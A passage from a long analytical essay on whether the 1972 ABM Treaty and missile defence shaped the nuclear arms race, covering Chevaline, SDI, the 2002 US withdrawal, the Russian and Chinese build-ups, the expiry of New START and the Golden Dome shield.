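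The United States also began deploying MIRVs before the treaty, on the Minuteman III in 1970 and the Poseidon submarine missile in 1971. The Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s, and its largest increases came after that. This timing suggests that Moscow was catching up with an American technology, which it would have wanted to do with or without the treaty.

The American record is harder to reconcile with McNamara's theory. He had approved multiple warheads partly as insurance against a large Soviet missile defense. The treaty largely removed that reason by ruling out such a defense, but the United States kept deploying multiple-warhead missiles. The number of warheads on its land-based and submarine missiles rose from about 4,000 in 1972 to about 7,300 in 1978. By then planners had found other uses for them, and the factories and submarine conversions were already paid for or under way.

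The critics' theory has similar difficulties. The treaty did prevent a large defence of missile silos, which would have made accurate warheads less useful, but neither country made much use of the one silo site the treaty allowed it. A larger silo defence might also have led the other country to build even more warheads to get through it.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay says that the arsenals stopped growing mainly because the Cold War ended. If they stopped growing because political hostility eased, that hostility may also explain why they grew for so long. The arsenals then shrank by about half while the treaty was in force and the silos were still undefended, so the lack of defences could not have been enough by itself to make them grow.

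The counts show that banning shields is not enough to stop a nuclear build-up, but not whether the treaty made the build-up smaller or larger. McNamara had expected 650 extra Soviet missiles to offset much of a heavy American shield. The Soviet Union went on to add nearly 9,000 warheads even though the United States had no such shield. American interceptors therefore cannot explain most of the Soviet growth, although a heavy shield might have increased it further.

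### Britain and the Moscow shield

The Soviet interceptors around Moscow offer a more direct test, because other countries had to decide how to respond to an actual missile defense. The interceptors were a serious problem for Britain, because its strategy depended on being able to destroy Moscow without American help, and sometimes it had only one missile submarine at sea.

The British submarine carried sixteen American-built Polaris missiles with three warheads each. Each missile's three warheads fell close together on the same target, so one interceptor with a large nuclear warhead might destroy all three. In the worst case for Britain, sixteen well-aimed interceptors could stop the entire attack, and the treaty allowed Moscow 100.

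British officials considered buying more submarines. Keeping two on patrol would have required a fleet of at least five. The navy preferred the American Poseidon missile, which could carry up to 13 warheads, so one submarine could have carried 208. In late 1973 Edward Heath's government instead chose to modify Polaris in a secret project called Chevaline.

Chevaline cut the number of warheads on each missile from three to two and used the space for 27 decoys. A submarine would send up 464 objects, only 32 of them warheads. The engineers also hardened the warheads against radiation from exploding interceptors and spread the objects out so that one explosion could not destroy them all.

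Chevaline, Britain's project to get Polaris warheads past Moscow's missile defences, had cost about £1 billion by 1979. Successive governments kept it secret until Francis Pym, the defence secretary, announced it in 1980. It was in service from 1982 to 1996. The heavier payload reduced the missile's range from 2,500 to 1,950 nautical miles, which gave the submarines less ocean to hide in and forced them to patrol closer to Soviet forces. Moscow's defences therefore made British retaliation less secure without being used.

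This supports McNamara's prediction that a country will pay a lot to overcome a shield. But Britain's response to the shield reduced the number of warheads on each submarine from 48 to 32. Warhead totals can therefore miss part of an arms race, since they would show this change as disarmament even though Britain had spent heavily to make its threat more effective.

American planners had worked on a similar set of decoys, called Antelope, but dropped it because missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs) could overwhelm the Moscow interceptors at less cost. By the end of 1972, American submarines alone carried about 2,400 warheads. Even if 100 interceptors had each destroyed one, more than 2,000 warheads would have got through. Moscow's defenses helped to justify the first American MIRVs, but they cannot explain why the United States deployed so many.

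The treaty also helped Britain in a way that the warhead counts do not measure. Because it capped the Moscow system at 100 interceptors, British engineers knew roughly what they had to beat. Without that cap, they would have had to guess how large the system might be when Chevaline was ready. A modest upgrade might not have been enough, and buying Poseidon or more submarines would have looked more sensible.

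### Did Soviet leaders think they could retaliate?

The argument for the treaty assumes that each side is confident it can retaliate. In *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long used Soviet evidence to argue that Soviet leaders lacked this confidence. American missiles were becoming more accurate, and the United States was getting better at finding Soviet submarines and threatening the command system that would order a response.

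How the Soviet Union operated its forces gives some reason to take this seriously. Norris and Cochran estimate that it kept only 15 to 20 per cent of its missile submarines at sea and did not keep its bombers on alert. The United States had about 60 per cent of its submarines at sea and some 30 per cent of its bombers on alert. Soviet retaliation therefore relied heavily on missiles in silos, just as silos were becoming easier to destroy.

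By McNamara's standard, the Soviet Union still had more than enough warheads left. In 1989 it had about 3,600 on submarines. If 15 to 20 per cent of them were at sea, that is roughly 550 to 730, more than the 400 he thought would devastate the Soviet Union. But the comparison holds only if American forces could not find and sink the submarines first. Soviet leaders also had to worry whether anyone would be alive and able to give the order.

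Soviet leaders spent heavily on making their missiles harder to find. By 1989 the Soviet Union had about 170 SS-25 missiles on trucks and had begun placing the ten-warhead SS-24 on trains. A government confident in its silos would have had less reason to buy mobile missiles, but it might still have bought them as a precaution against future American missiles. The purchases therefore do not prove that Soviet leaders expected to lose their deterrent.

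If Green and Long are right, the treaty left out half the problem. Banning missile defenses protects warheads only after launch, and Soviet leaders may have been more worried about losing them on the ground. That fear would help explain why they kept building after 1972. It would also explain why they reacted so strongly to plans for an American missile defense, which would have had to stop only the warheads that survived an American first strike.

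### Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983 Ronald Reagan asked Americans whether it would be better to save lives than to avenge them, and called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". His objection to mutual vulnerability was mainly moral, much like Donald Brennan's a decade earlier. He thought a president should be able to offer his people more than revenge after their deaths.

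Reagan acknowledged in the same speech that a country with both missiles and defences might seem to be preparing for aggression. He hoped that defences would eventually allow both sides to give up their missiles. But only a nearly perfect shield could have replaced the threat of retaliation, and the United States would still have had to rely on that threat while building the shield.

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars", explored lasers, particle beams, and small rockets that would orbit the earth and hit missiles after they were launched. Article V of the treaty banned testing such weapons in space, so the program could not get very far without violating it.

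### The broad reading of the treaty

In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new interpretation of the treaty, which became known as the broad reading, under which much of this testing would be legal. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, was its main architect.

The dispute began with Article II, which defines an ABM system as a system to counter strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Under the narrow, or restrictive, reading, that list only gives examples from 1972, so the definition also covers lasers and anything else that shoots down missiles, and Article V bans testing them in space.

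On the broad reading, the list is complete and Article V covers only the kinds of equipment that existed in 1972. Newer technology falls under Agreed Statement D, the note on "other physical principles", which called for talks before deployment but did not mention testing. The United States could therefore test a space laser as long as it did not deploy one.

In *Weighing the Evidence*, a Heritage Foundation paper supporting the broad reading, Holmes and Weinrod (1987) argued that Agreed Statement D would have been pointless if Articles II and V already covered new technology. They also noted that other parts of the treaty mention testing explicitly, so the negotiators knew how to ban it when they wanted to. When Secretary of State William Rogers sent the treaty to Congress, he said it would not permit deployment of new kinds of systems, but he did not mention testing.

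Defenders of the narrow reading have a good answer to the first point. Article V would not cover a laser at a fixed site on land, so Agreed Statement D still served a purpose. The word "currently" also makes more sense if the negotiators expected the list to change. And under the broad reading, oddly, a country may not test an old-fashioned interceptor in space but may test a much more capable laser there.

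Holmes and Weinrod replied that the text was at best ambiguous. They pointed out that John Rhinelander, a member of the negotiating team who later called the text clear, had worried in a 1972 memo about imprecise wording. Their criticism of the drafting is fair, but unclear wording does not by itself favour the reading that removes most of the restriction, especially when the administration had followed the stricter reading until 1985.

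According to Holmes and Weinrod, the broad reading would have allowed the United States to intercept missiles in space during tests, track rockets just after launch with orbiting sensors, and connect airborne sensors to interceptors on the ground. Such tests are among the first visible signs that a country may be preparing a nationwide defence. The Soviet Union could object to them under the narrow reading, but under the broad one it might have had to wait until deployment, when it would have had much less time to respond.

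The administration kept running SDI under the narrow reading while claiming that the broad one was legally correct. In 1987 SDI had thirteen projects for testing parts and techniques without building a complete system. Holmes and Weinrod complained that these limits kept scientists from building on early successes. Since they wanted SDI to go faster, their complaint is good evidence that the treaty was slowing it down, though it does not show that the technology would have worked. By 1995 Greenburg could describe the narrow reading as the accepted one.

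### Did SDI speed up the cuts?

Talks on reducing strategic weapons began in June 1982, nine months before Reagan's speech. They ended with the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, which George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 31 July 1991. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers carrying no more than 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules.

Spring and Holmes give SDI much of the credit for Soviet arms agreements. They note that the Soviet Union agreed to a 1987 treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, and later to START I, only after the United States made clear it would press ahead with missile defence. They add that the Clinton administration, which cut back the programme, had initiated no major arms agreement with Russia by 1995. In their view, Moscow makes concessions when it faces a determined American defence programme.

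The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) probably helped bring Soviet negotiators back to arms talks, because limiting it was one of their main aims. They had walked out in November 1983, when the United States deployed new missiles in Europe. In January 1985 they agreed to return to negotiations that covered defence as well as strategic and intermediate-range missiles.

The dispute over SDI then made agreement harder. When Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986, they came close to agreeing on enormous cuts. Gorbachev insisted that SDI stay in the laboratory for ten years, Reagan refused, and the summit ended without a deal. The two sides made progress as Gorbachev gave up this condition. In 1987 he agreed to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately, and in September 1989 his government dropped its demand for an agreement on defences before signing START.

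The Soviet Union signed START without limits on SDI, which it would probably have demanded if fear of SDI had been the main reason for the cuts. By then Gorbachev was trying to reform a failing economy and end the confrontation with the West, and he had agreed to tear down the Krasnoyarsk radar. These changes explain the timing better than American defences that did not yet exist. SDI may have brought the Soviets back to negotiations sooner, but it probably then delayed the agreement.

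SDI did not set off a Soviet rush to build warheads either. The Soviet total grew by 68 per cent in the five years before the programme was announced in 1983 and by 25 per cent in the six years after. This doesn't disprove McNamara's theory, because the United States never deployed the shield and Moscow had little reason to spend heavily on defeating one that might never appear. A weak economy and earlier agreements may also have slowed the growth.

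The ABM Treaty still mattered to the Soviet side. In June 1991 its negotiators declared that an American withdrawal from the treaty could be grounds for the Soviet Union to leave START. They were willing to reduce their missiles without new limits on SDI, but they wanted to keep the treaty's limits on deployment. The declaration is the strongest evidence that the treaty helped make deep cuts possible, but it was a negotiating statement that was easy to make and did not commit Moscow to leaving START.

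The Congressional Research Service attributes the sharp fall in Russian warheads to START combined with financial difficulties that slowed the replacement of old missiles. By Russia's declarations, the total fell from 10,271 in September 1990 to 6,758 in January 1997 and 5,518 in January 2002. The Arms Control Association gives 5,483 for July 2002, the month after the ABM Treaty ended. The United States, which had far more money, also cut its deployed strategic warheads from more than 10,000 in 1991 to fewer than 6,000 by 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009).

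## What followed the American withdrawal?

The arms race that critics of the withdrawal expected did not come for at least fifteen years. The United States built a small missile defense system with a poor test record, and both it and Russia kept cutting their deployed warheads. Then in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons and blamed the withdrawal for them. China has more than doubled its arsenal since 2019, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads expired in February 2026. The withdrawal probably contributed to some of this, but the evidence differs for Russia and China.

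### Why Bush left

George W. Bush argued that the treaty dealt with the wrong threat. He said in his announcement of 13 December 2001, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, that it hindered work on defences against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". "Rogue states" meant small hostile countries such as North Korea and Iran. Bush also cited the attacks of 11 September, although no missile shield could have stopped the hijacked airliners.

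His defence secretary had been arguing for a shield since before those attacks. In *Toward 21st-Century Deterrence*, Rumsfeld (2001) asked Wall Street Journal readers to imagine a rogue state that could hit American or European cities. If it invaded a neighbour, the West would have to accept the invasion, resist and put its own cities at risk, or attack first. He thought "intentional vulnerability" would make it very hard to build a coalition against the invader. Rumsfeld worried about losing the freedom to act as well as losing a city. In Powell's model, a shield also gives its owner more of that freedom, though often with a greater risk of being hit.

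Rumsfeld thought the lack of defences encouraged poor countries to build missiles. He predicted that a shield would discourage them, much as American sea power discourages other countries from building large navies.

Rumsfeld wrote that "Russia is not our enemy" and that the shield could not stop Russia's thousands of missiles. He told a House committee that the treaty "had a value" and had made relations between the two countries more stable for a period, according to *Rumsfeld Disavows ABM Treaty As Cornerstone of Strategic Stability* (Porth, 2001). His case therefore depended on Russia remaining friendly. But his own article gave reason to doubt that it would, because it listed examples of how quickly the world changes, including Iran's turn from ally to enemy within a few years.

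In its notice of withdrawal, the United States cited the spread of long-range missiles and of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as the "extraordinary events" that the treaty required, and did not accuse Russia of anything. Washington had repeatedly proposed that the two countries leave together, but Putin refused. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. In his *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2002), Bush said the task now was to deploy defences against "limited missile attacks".

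### Forty-four interceptors

The first interceptors went into silos at Fort Greely, Alaska, in 2004. The system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), tries to hit warheads while they coast through space. A rocket carries up a "kill vehicle", which has no explosive and steers itself into the warhead to destroy it by collision. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a balloon decoy travels as fast as a warhead and the defender has to tell them apart.

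The Pentagon once planned to stop at 30 interceptors. In 2013 the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, revived a plan for 44, and the Missile Defense Agency installed the last of them in November 2017, according to *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, a guide by the American think tank CSIS. The ABM Treaty had allowed 100 interceptors, but it would still have prohibited this system because it protects the whole country and stands thousands of kilometres from both Washington and the silo field at Grand Forks.

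Rumsfeld told Congress in 2001 that the United States would not deploy an untested system. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system went into service after some successful tests, but later failed three in a row. Congress then demanded a repair plan. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the plan arrived seven months late and lacked the detail needed to judge it, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

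In February 2016 the GAO concluded that the Missile Defense Agency had not shown in flight tests that it could defend the United States against the existing missile threat. *GAO Issues Blistering Report on National Missile Defense* (Isaacs 2016), written for an advocacy group critical of the programme, quoted this finding. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system first intercepted a target comparable to an intercontinental missile on 30 May 2017, as Defense Daily reported, thirteen years after the first interceptors went into their silos. In March 2019 the agency fired two interceptors at one such target and succeeded again. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2020) recorded that success but found that the agency had missed some of its delivery and testing goals for the year.

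Even if GMD worked perfectly, its effect would depend on the size of the other side's arsenal. Suppose the United States struck first and destroyed 90 per cent of its rival's warheads, as in the earlier example. Russia, with about 1,800 deployed warheads today, would have about 180 left. If all 44 American interceptors hit, 136 would still land. China in 2001 had about 20 missiles able to reach the mainland United States, each with one warhead. Two would have survived such an attack, and the United States could have fired 22 interceptors at each. A defence of this size did not seriously threaten Russia's ability to retaliate, but it might have stopped China's retaliation.

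### Russia's restrained reaction

DVIDS, an American military news service, reported before the withdrawal that critics expected missile defence to start a new arms race. Rumsfeld replied that a country reducing its own vulnerability "doesn't threaten anybody". His reply missed McNamara's point that missile defence can threaten a rival's ability to retaliate, but for the next few years he appeared to be right about Russia.

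Putin responded with a statement on the day of Bush's announcement. Sergey Lavrov (2001), Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, circulated Putin's statement in *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative*. Putin played down any danger to Russia but objected to the damage to arms-control law, and he wanted a legal agreement to cut each side to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads. The White House's *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001) welcomed his statement the same day and agreed that Russia was in no danger.

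On 24 May 2002, three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended, Putin and Bush signed the Moscow Treaty, which required each country to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. It had no inspections of its own and did not require either side to destroy the warheads it removed from service. Leaving the ABM Treaty did not prevent these cuts, but the Moscow Treaty is not evidence that leaving made them easier, because Bush had already promised to cut American forces to that level when he announced the withdrawal.

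Russia's only prompt retaliation was a legal step. On 14 June 2002, the day after the ABM Treaty ended, it declared that it was no longer bound by START II. This 1993 agreement, which had never taken effect, would have limited each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. Russia's parliament had approved it in 2000 on the understanding that Russia could leave if the United States abandoned the ABM Treaty.

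The Moscow Treaty's lower limits made up for the loss of START II's limits on numbers, but nothing replaced START II's ban on multiple-warhead missiles in silos, which are tempting targets for a first strike. Russia began deploying a new multiple-warhead missile, the Yars, around 2010. The American withdrawal gave Russia a good reason to drop START II, but Russia might have dropped it anyway. Moscow had never liked the ban, because putting several warheads on each missile was the cheapest way to keep up with the United States, and the Russian parliament had taken seven years to approve the treaty.

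The number of warheads kept falling. Russia declared 5,518 strategic warheads in January 2002. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that it had about 1,588 deployed in 2022, according to Glavcom's *Росія наростила кількість готових до запуску ядерних боєголовок*, a Ukrainian news report. The two figures are based on different counting rules, but the difference in rules can't account for a fall of about 70 per cent.

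Rumsfeld's forecast about small countries was less accurate. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and an intercontinental missile in 2017. He was right that the threat would grow, but the American shield did not discourage North Korea from developing these weapons. The shield was arguably too weak to discourage anyone.

### The weapons Putin announced in 2018

On 1 March 2018 Putin devoted the last part of his annual address to new weapons, with videos. Cooper, in *Russia's Invincible Weapons*, lists six:

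- Sarmat, a heavy intercontinental missile that can carry many warheads
- Avangard, a warhead that glides through the upper atmosphere and can change course after a missile releases it
- Kinzhal, a fast missile launched from an aircraft
- a cruise missile with a nuclear engine, which in principle gives it almost unlimited range
- a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a nuclear warhead
- a laser, whose purpose Putin did not explain

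Putin blamed the United States, saying Russia had been working intensively on new weapons ever since the American withdrawal, according to *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons*, a report by the state news agency TASS. He added that Russia had warned in 2004 that it would do this. "No one listened to us then," he said, according to RFE/RL. "So listen to us now."

The designs give his explanation some support. Brookings' *Putin on the nukes* describes one of the videos, in which Sarmat flies over the South Pole to avoid American defences. American radars and interceptors mainly cover the northern routes from Russia and North Korea. Avangard flies lower than an ordinary warhead for much of its journey, and GMD can hit targets only in space. The cruise missile and the drone never go into space. A country that faced no missile shield would have little reason to pay for a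 nuclear engine that lets a missile take a roundabout route.

Other evidence counts against the claim that the withdrawal led Russia to develop these weapons. Soviet engineers began work on a gliding warhead in the 1980s, when Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was under way but the treaty was still in force. Russia announced a test of such a warhead in early 2004, so the programme was well advanced less than two years after the withdrawal. The withdrawal may have increased the programme's funding but did not start it. Russia would have needed a new heavy missile in any case, because the SS-18, the Soviet missile that Sarmat replaces, was nearing the end of its life and came from a factory in Ukraine. Kinzhal is useful mainly against ships and targets in Europe.

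Putin also had an election on 18 March. The Kremlin usually holds the address in December but had postponed it, and *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech* (Coalson and Schreck, 2018) reports critics' complaints that the delay gave him free campaign advertising. A weapon that no American defence could stop was useful campaign material, whatever the reason for building it. In 2001, when he wanted good relations with Washington, he had said that Russia could already overcome any shield. Each statement suited his needs at the time, so neither is strong evidence of what Russian planners believed.

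Russian officials also feared that accurate American missiles with conventional warheads might one day destroy some of their silos without a nuclear war. This fear is partly an alternative to Putin's explanation for the new weapons and partly an addition to it. A small missile shield matters more when fewer Russian missiles survive an attack, so a planner who feared precision weapons would also have had more reason to fear American interceptors.

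Sarmat and Kinzhal would probably exist even if the treaty had survived. The withdrawal may have sped up Avangard's development. The nuclear-powered cruise missile and the drone are the hardest to explain without missile defence, but Russia didn't need them to get past 44 interceptors. They make more sense as preparation for a much larger defence, consistent with McNamara's rule of planning for "a worst plausible case". Or they may be a way to win attention and prestige.

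### China's build-up

American missile defence should have mattered most to China. It never signed the ABM Treaty, but the treaty had protected its small nuclear force by limiting American defences. The light missile defence that McNamara announced in 1967 was directed at China, and a system built to stop North Korean missiles could also stop some Chinese ones.

The timing of China's nuclear buildup does not fit well with the American withdrawal as its cause. SIPRI put China's stockpile at about 290 warheads in January 2019, more than sixteen years after the treaty ended. The stockpile then grew to about 620 by January 2026. In 2021, American researchers studying commercial satellite images found about 300 new missile silos in China's northern deserts. The Pentagon expects China to have 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades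 of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026).

Some of the modernisation began well before the withdrawal. China first tested the DF-31, a road-mobile long-range missile, in 1999 after years of development, and had worked on putting multiple warheads on a single missile since the 1980s. In December 2001 American intelligence predicted that by 2015 China would have 75 to 100 warheads aimed mainly at the United States, up from about 20. A force that size would be much harder to destroy and could get some warheads past a limited missile defence. Missile defence may have been one reason for this early growth, but China's vulnerability to a first strike was enough to justify it.

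The later surge is too large for GMD to explain. Another 44 warheads that could survive an attack, or fewer with good decoys, would have been enough for China to be sure of overcoming GMD's 44 interceptors, but it added more than 300 in seven years. Fear of future American shields could explain more of the increase. American officials said that in 2021 China tested a gliding weapon that flew most of the way round the earth, while Beijing said it had tested a reusable spacecraft. Such a weapon, like Sarmat, could approach the United States from the south.

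Silos make a first strike harder because the attacker has to hit hundreds of them, but they do not help a warhead get past an interceptor. They would make sense if Chinese leaders feared that the United States could find and destroy their mobile missiles with nuclear or precision conventional weapons. A larger arsenal might also make Washington more reluctant to threaten nuclear use in a war over Taiwan, and President Xi Jinping has said he wants world-class armed forces. These aims would remain even if the United States dismantled every interceptor.

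Chinese leaders have criticised American missile defences for decades, but unlike Putin, they have not publicly tied their build-up to the 2002 withdrawal. They also don't publish the size of their arsenal or explain how they decide on it. The direct evidence that the withdrawal mattered is therefore weaker for China than for Russia, although the logic of the ABM argument fits China better.

### Why a late reaction proves little

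McNamara's theory allows for delays, and Russia had little money for new missiles in 2002. But the longer the delay, the more other causes are possible. Over fifteen years, Russia's oil income changed, its Soviet missiles aged, and its relations with the West changed after it seized Crimea in 2014.

Putin's speech is only weak evidence that the American withdrawal drove Russian planning, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the chance of seeing new Russian weapons by 2018 was 60 per cent if the withdrawal had driven planning, and perhaps 40 per cent if it had made no difference, since Russia would still have had old missiles to replace and an election to hold. Someone who began undecided, at 50 per cent, should then become only 60 per cent confident that the withdrawal was the cause. A crash programme begun in 2003 would have been stronger evidence. If the chance of such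 a programme was 40 per cent with the withdrawal as the cause and 5 per cent otherwise, the same person should become about 89 per cent confident.

The quiet years after the withdrawal are no better as evidence for its supporters. McNamara had predicted that a heavy shield would provoke a build-up, but the United States had only 30 interceptors a decade after it left the treaty. Russia could wait to see whether more would follow, and reducing its arsenal in the meantime was cheaper. Private Soviet papers eventually helped explain the Krasnoyarsk radar. Comparable Russian and Chinese papers, showing when leaders approved these weapons and what they expected the United States to build, would be better evidence than the dates of speeches.

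### The end of New START

In 2010 Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev, then the Russian president, signed New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia said then that the treaty could last only if the United States did not build up its missile defences in a way that threatened Russian forces. The Soviet Union had given a similar warning about START I in 1991. Yet New START lasted its full fifteen years without the ABM Treaty, so limiting missiles did not require a ban on missile defences.

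The treaty also let each side monitor the other's nuclear forces. Inspectors visited bases, and the two governments exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about weapons movements, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no* (2026). Russia suspended its participation after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. SIPRI estimates that Russia's deployed warheads rose from 1,588 in 2022 to 1,796 in January 2026, while the American total was about 1,770. Both figures are above the treaty limit partly because New START counted each bomber as a single warhead. Even without bombers, SIPRI's estimates for Russian missiles add up to 1,596, slightly over the limit, but outside estimates are not exact enough to prove a breach.

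Putin offered in September 2025 to keep New START's main limits for another year. President Donald Trump never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called it badly negotiated, accused Russia of violating it and said he wanted a better treaty that included China. China refuses to join because it has about 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have around 4,000 each, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. The war in Ukraine and the American wish to include China had little to do with the ABM Treaty, but Trump's planned Golden Dome shield has made missile defence a larger obstacle to any successor to New START.

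Experts told Reuters that each country could deploy hundreds more warheads within a couple of years, and that without the treaty's information both might plan for the worst. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months ended in August, there was no dialogue and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals, a source told Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and agreed to no limits, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

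## Should nuclear rivals still stay vulnerable to each other?

The United States now has two large nuclear rivals instead of one, and some American strategists argue that it can no longer safely stay vulnerable to either. Two rivals acting together could destroy more American weapons than one could alone. But they could destroy only the weapons they can find, so the United States can reduce the danger by hiding more of its weapons, without shielding its cities.

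### What Golden Dome is supposed to stop

From 1999, the United States sought defences against small attacks by countries such as North Korea and relied on retaliation to deter Russia and China (Panda, 2026, *For homeland missile defense, think Golden Zones, not a Golden Dome*). President Trump's order of 27 January 2025 dropped this distinction. It called for defences against "any foreign aerial attack on the Homeland", eventually including a nuclear power's attack on American cities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump's Misguided "Golden Dome" Gambit* (2025). That May, Trump promised that a $175 billion shield would be ready within three years and "close to 100%" effective. The Spokesman-Review's *Defense panels still not clear on Golden Dome's attributes* found few if any experts who believed him.

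The Pentagon is starting with a smaller system. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that the first stage would connect the armed services' existing equipment and be complete by 2028. It would defend against an attack by a small hostile state or a "decapitation" strike, a surprise attack meant to kill a country's leaders before they can order retaliation. A second stage, due by 2035, would add new technology such as directed-energy weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).

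The most disputed part is a fleet of interceptors in orbit, which would hit missiles while their engines are still burning. Companies are competing to design them, and flight tests begin in 2027. Guetlein has told lawmakers that he will not put them into production if they prove unaffordable.

### The price

In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system with roughly the capabilities the order calls for would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Because the Pentagon had not released its plans, *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) prices CBO's own design, which has one layer of interceptors in space and three on the surface. The space layer accounts for about 60 per cent of the total, or some $720 billion. Defense One (2026) reported that the cost would fall to $448 billion without it.

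Guetlein estimates the cost at $185 billion over ten years and says outside estimates are based on a misunderstanding of his design. The Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on the design, so nobody outside the Pentagon can check this. His figure may be lower because he plans a much smaller system than the order describes, or because other budgets will pay for part of it.

CBO judged that a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack could overwhelm even the $1.2 trillion system, though the system could "fully engage" an attack by North Korea or a small one by Russia or China. Breaking Defense reported CBO's caution that "fully engage" does not mean "fully defeat", because no defence works every time. If the system had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each missile, for example, two out of twenty would get through on average.

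Guetlein has also said that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper weapons cannot work over the long term, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*. His point is close to Paul Nitze's second test, that adding to a defence should cost less than adding the missiles to beat it. Guetlein hopes newer technology will pass that test.

Congress may limit Golden Dome before technical problems do. For 2027, the Pentagon requested $17.5 billion through reconciliation, which lets the majority party pass a budget bill alone, and only about $400 million through the regular budget (Military Times, *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape*, 2026). In November 2026, the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee cut the request and said that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the programme (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome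 request in draft bill*, 2026). The programme's deputy director said that work was continuing with the previous year's money (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

### Two against one

The most important new argument for a shield is that mutual vulnerability cannot hold among three nuclear powers of similar strength. Peters (2026) makes this argument in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, a Heritage Foundation paper, reasoning that any two of them might combine in a first strike that neither could carry out alone. He also doubts that a country should leave its survival in the hands of several hostile governments, even if the arrangement once worked between two.

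Peters gives no figures, but we can extend the earlier example to three countries with 1,000 warheads each. As before, an attack with 1,000 warheads destroys 90 per cent of the weapons it can reach, and a second attack of the same size destroys 90 per cent of what is left.

| How the third country protects its 1,000 warheads | Left after one rival fires 1,000 | Left after two rivals fire 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
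| No protection | 100 | 10 |
| Defences that stop 1,000 incoming warheads | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 warheads hidden at sea | 190 | 109 |
| 500 warheads hidden at sea | 550 | 505 |

If attackers can reach all its weapons, the third country has 100 warheads left to deter one attacker but only ten to deter two. Peters is right about this case. But hiding 100 warheads at sea would save slightly more of the arsenal from a combined attack than defences able to stop 1,000 incoming warheads. With half the warheads at sea, the second attacker would destroy only 45 more.

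The result depends on submarines staying hidden, and two navies can search more of the ocean than one. If one rival could sink half of the submarines and the other could sink half of those left, 500 warheads at sea would shrink to 125. The attackers would also have to trust each other. Each would want its partner to suffer the retaliation, and an attacker that had fired all its missiles at the victim would have none left to deter its partner.

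The real American force is closer to the bottom row than the top one. If 60 per cent of the 981 warheads on its submarines in 2022 were at sea, the same share as in the late Cold War, about 590 would be out of reach of a missile attack by any number of countries. That might be enough for one rival by McNamara's standard of 400 delivered warheads, but dividing them between two rivals would leave about 295 for each, fewer than the 400 he required.

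Peters therefore reasonably asks whether the United States has enough weapons that would survive a first strike. The answer depends mainly on its submarines, bombers and silos. He calls a secure second-strike capability the ultimate source of stability in a world of three major nuclear powers, though he thinks it will probably require missile defences at home.

If the third country doubled its arsenal to match its two rivals combined, it could fire all 2,000 warheads at one of them and leave that rival with ten, which a shield could then stop. Peters warns that a country safe against two rivals and able to disarm one of them might look highly threatening. He concludes that stability among three may need political action as well as the right weapons. Moving existing warheads to sea causes less alarm than building more, because the total stays the same.

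### The single missile

Peters also worries that a rival might fire a handful of missiles at the United States during a war over an ally, hoping that Washington would negotiate rather than retaliate massively. A speaker quoted in CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In* imagined China taking "one shot" to test American resolve while it invaded Taiwan.

Against a good shield, the rival would have to launch dozens or hundreds of missiles to hit the same few targets. That would look like an all-out attack and invite an all-out response, so Peters expects the rival to give up the idea. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that CBO considered the opposite possibility, that a shield might deter small attacks but encourage large ones, since only a large one could get through. Peters's outcome seems more likely when the rival has little at stake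 than when its government is fighting for survival.

Peters also thinks a shield might make American leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons in extreme circumstances, which he counts as a benefit because enemies would know it. In Robert Powell's model of the same effect, a country with a shield acts more boldly and wins more disputes, but it can also end up more likely to be hit, a risk Peters leaves out.

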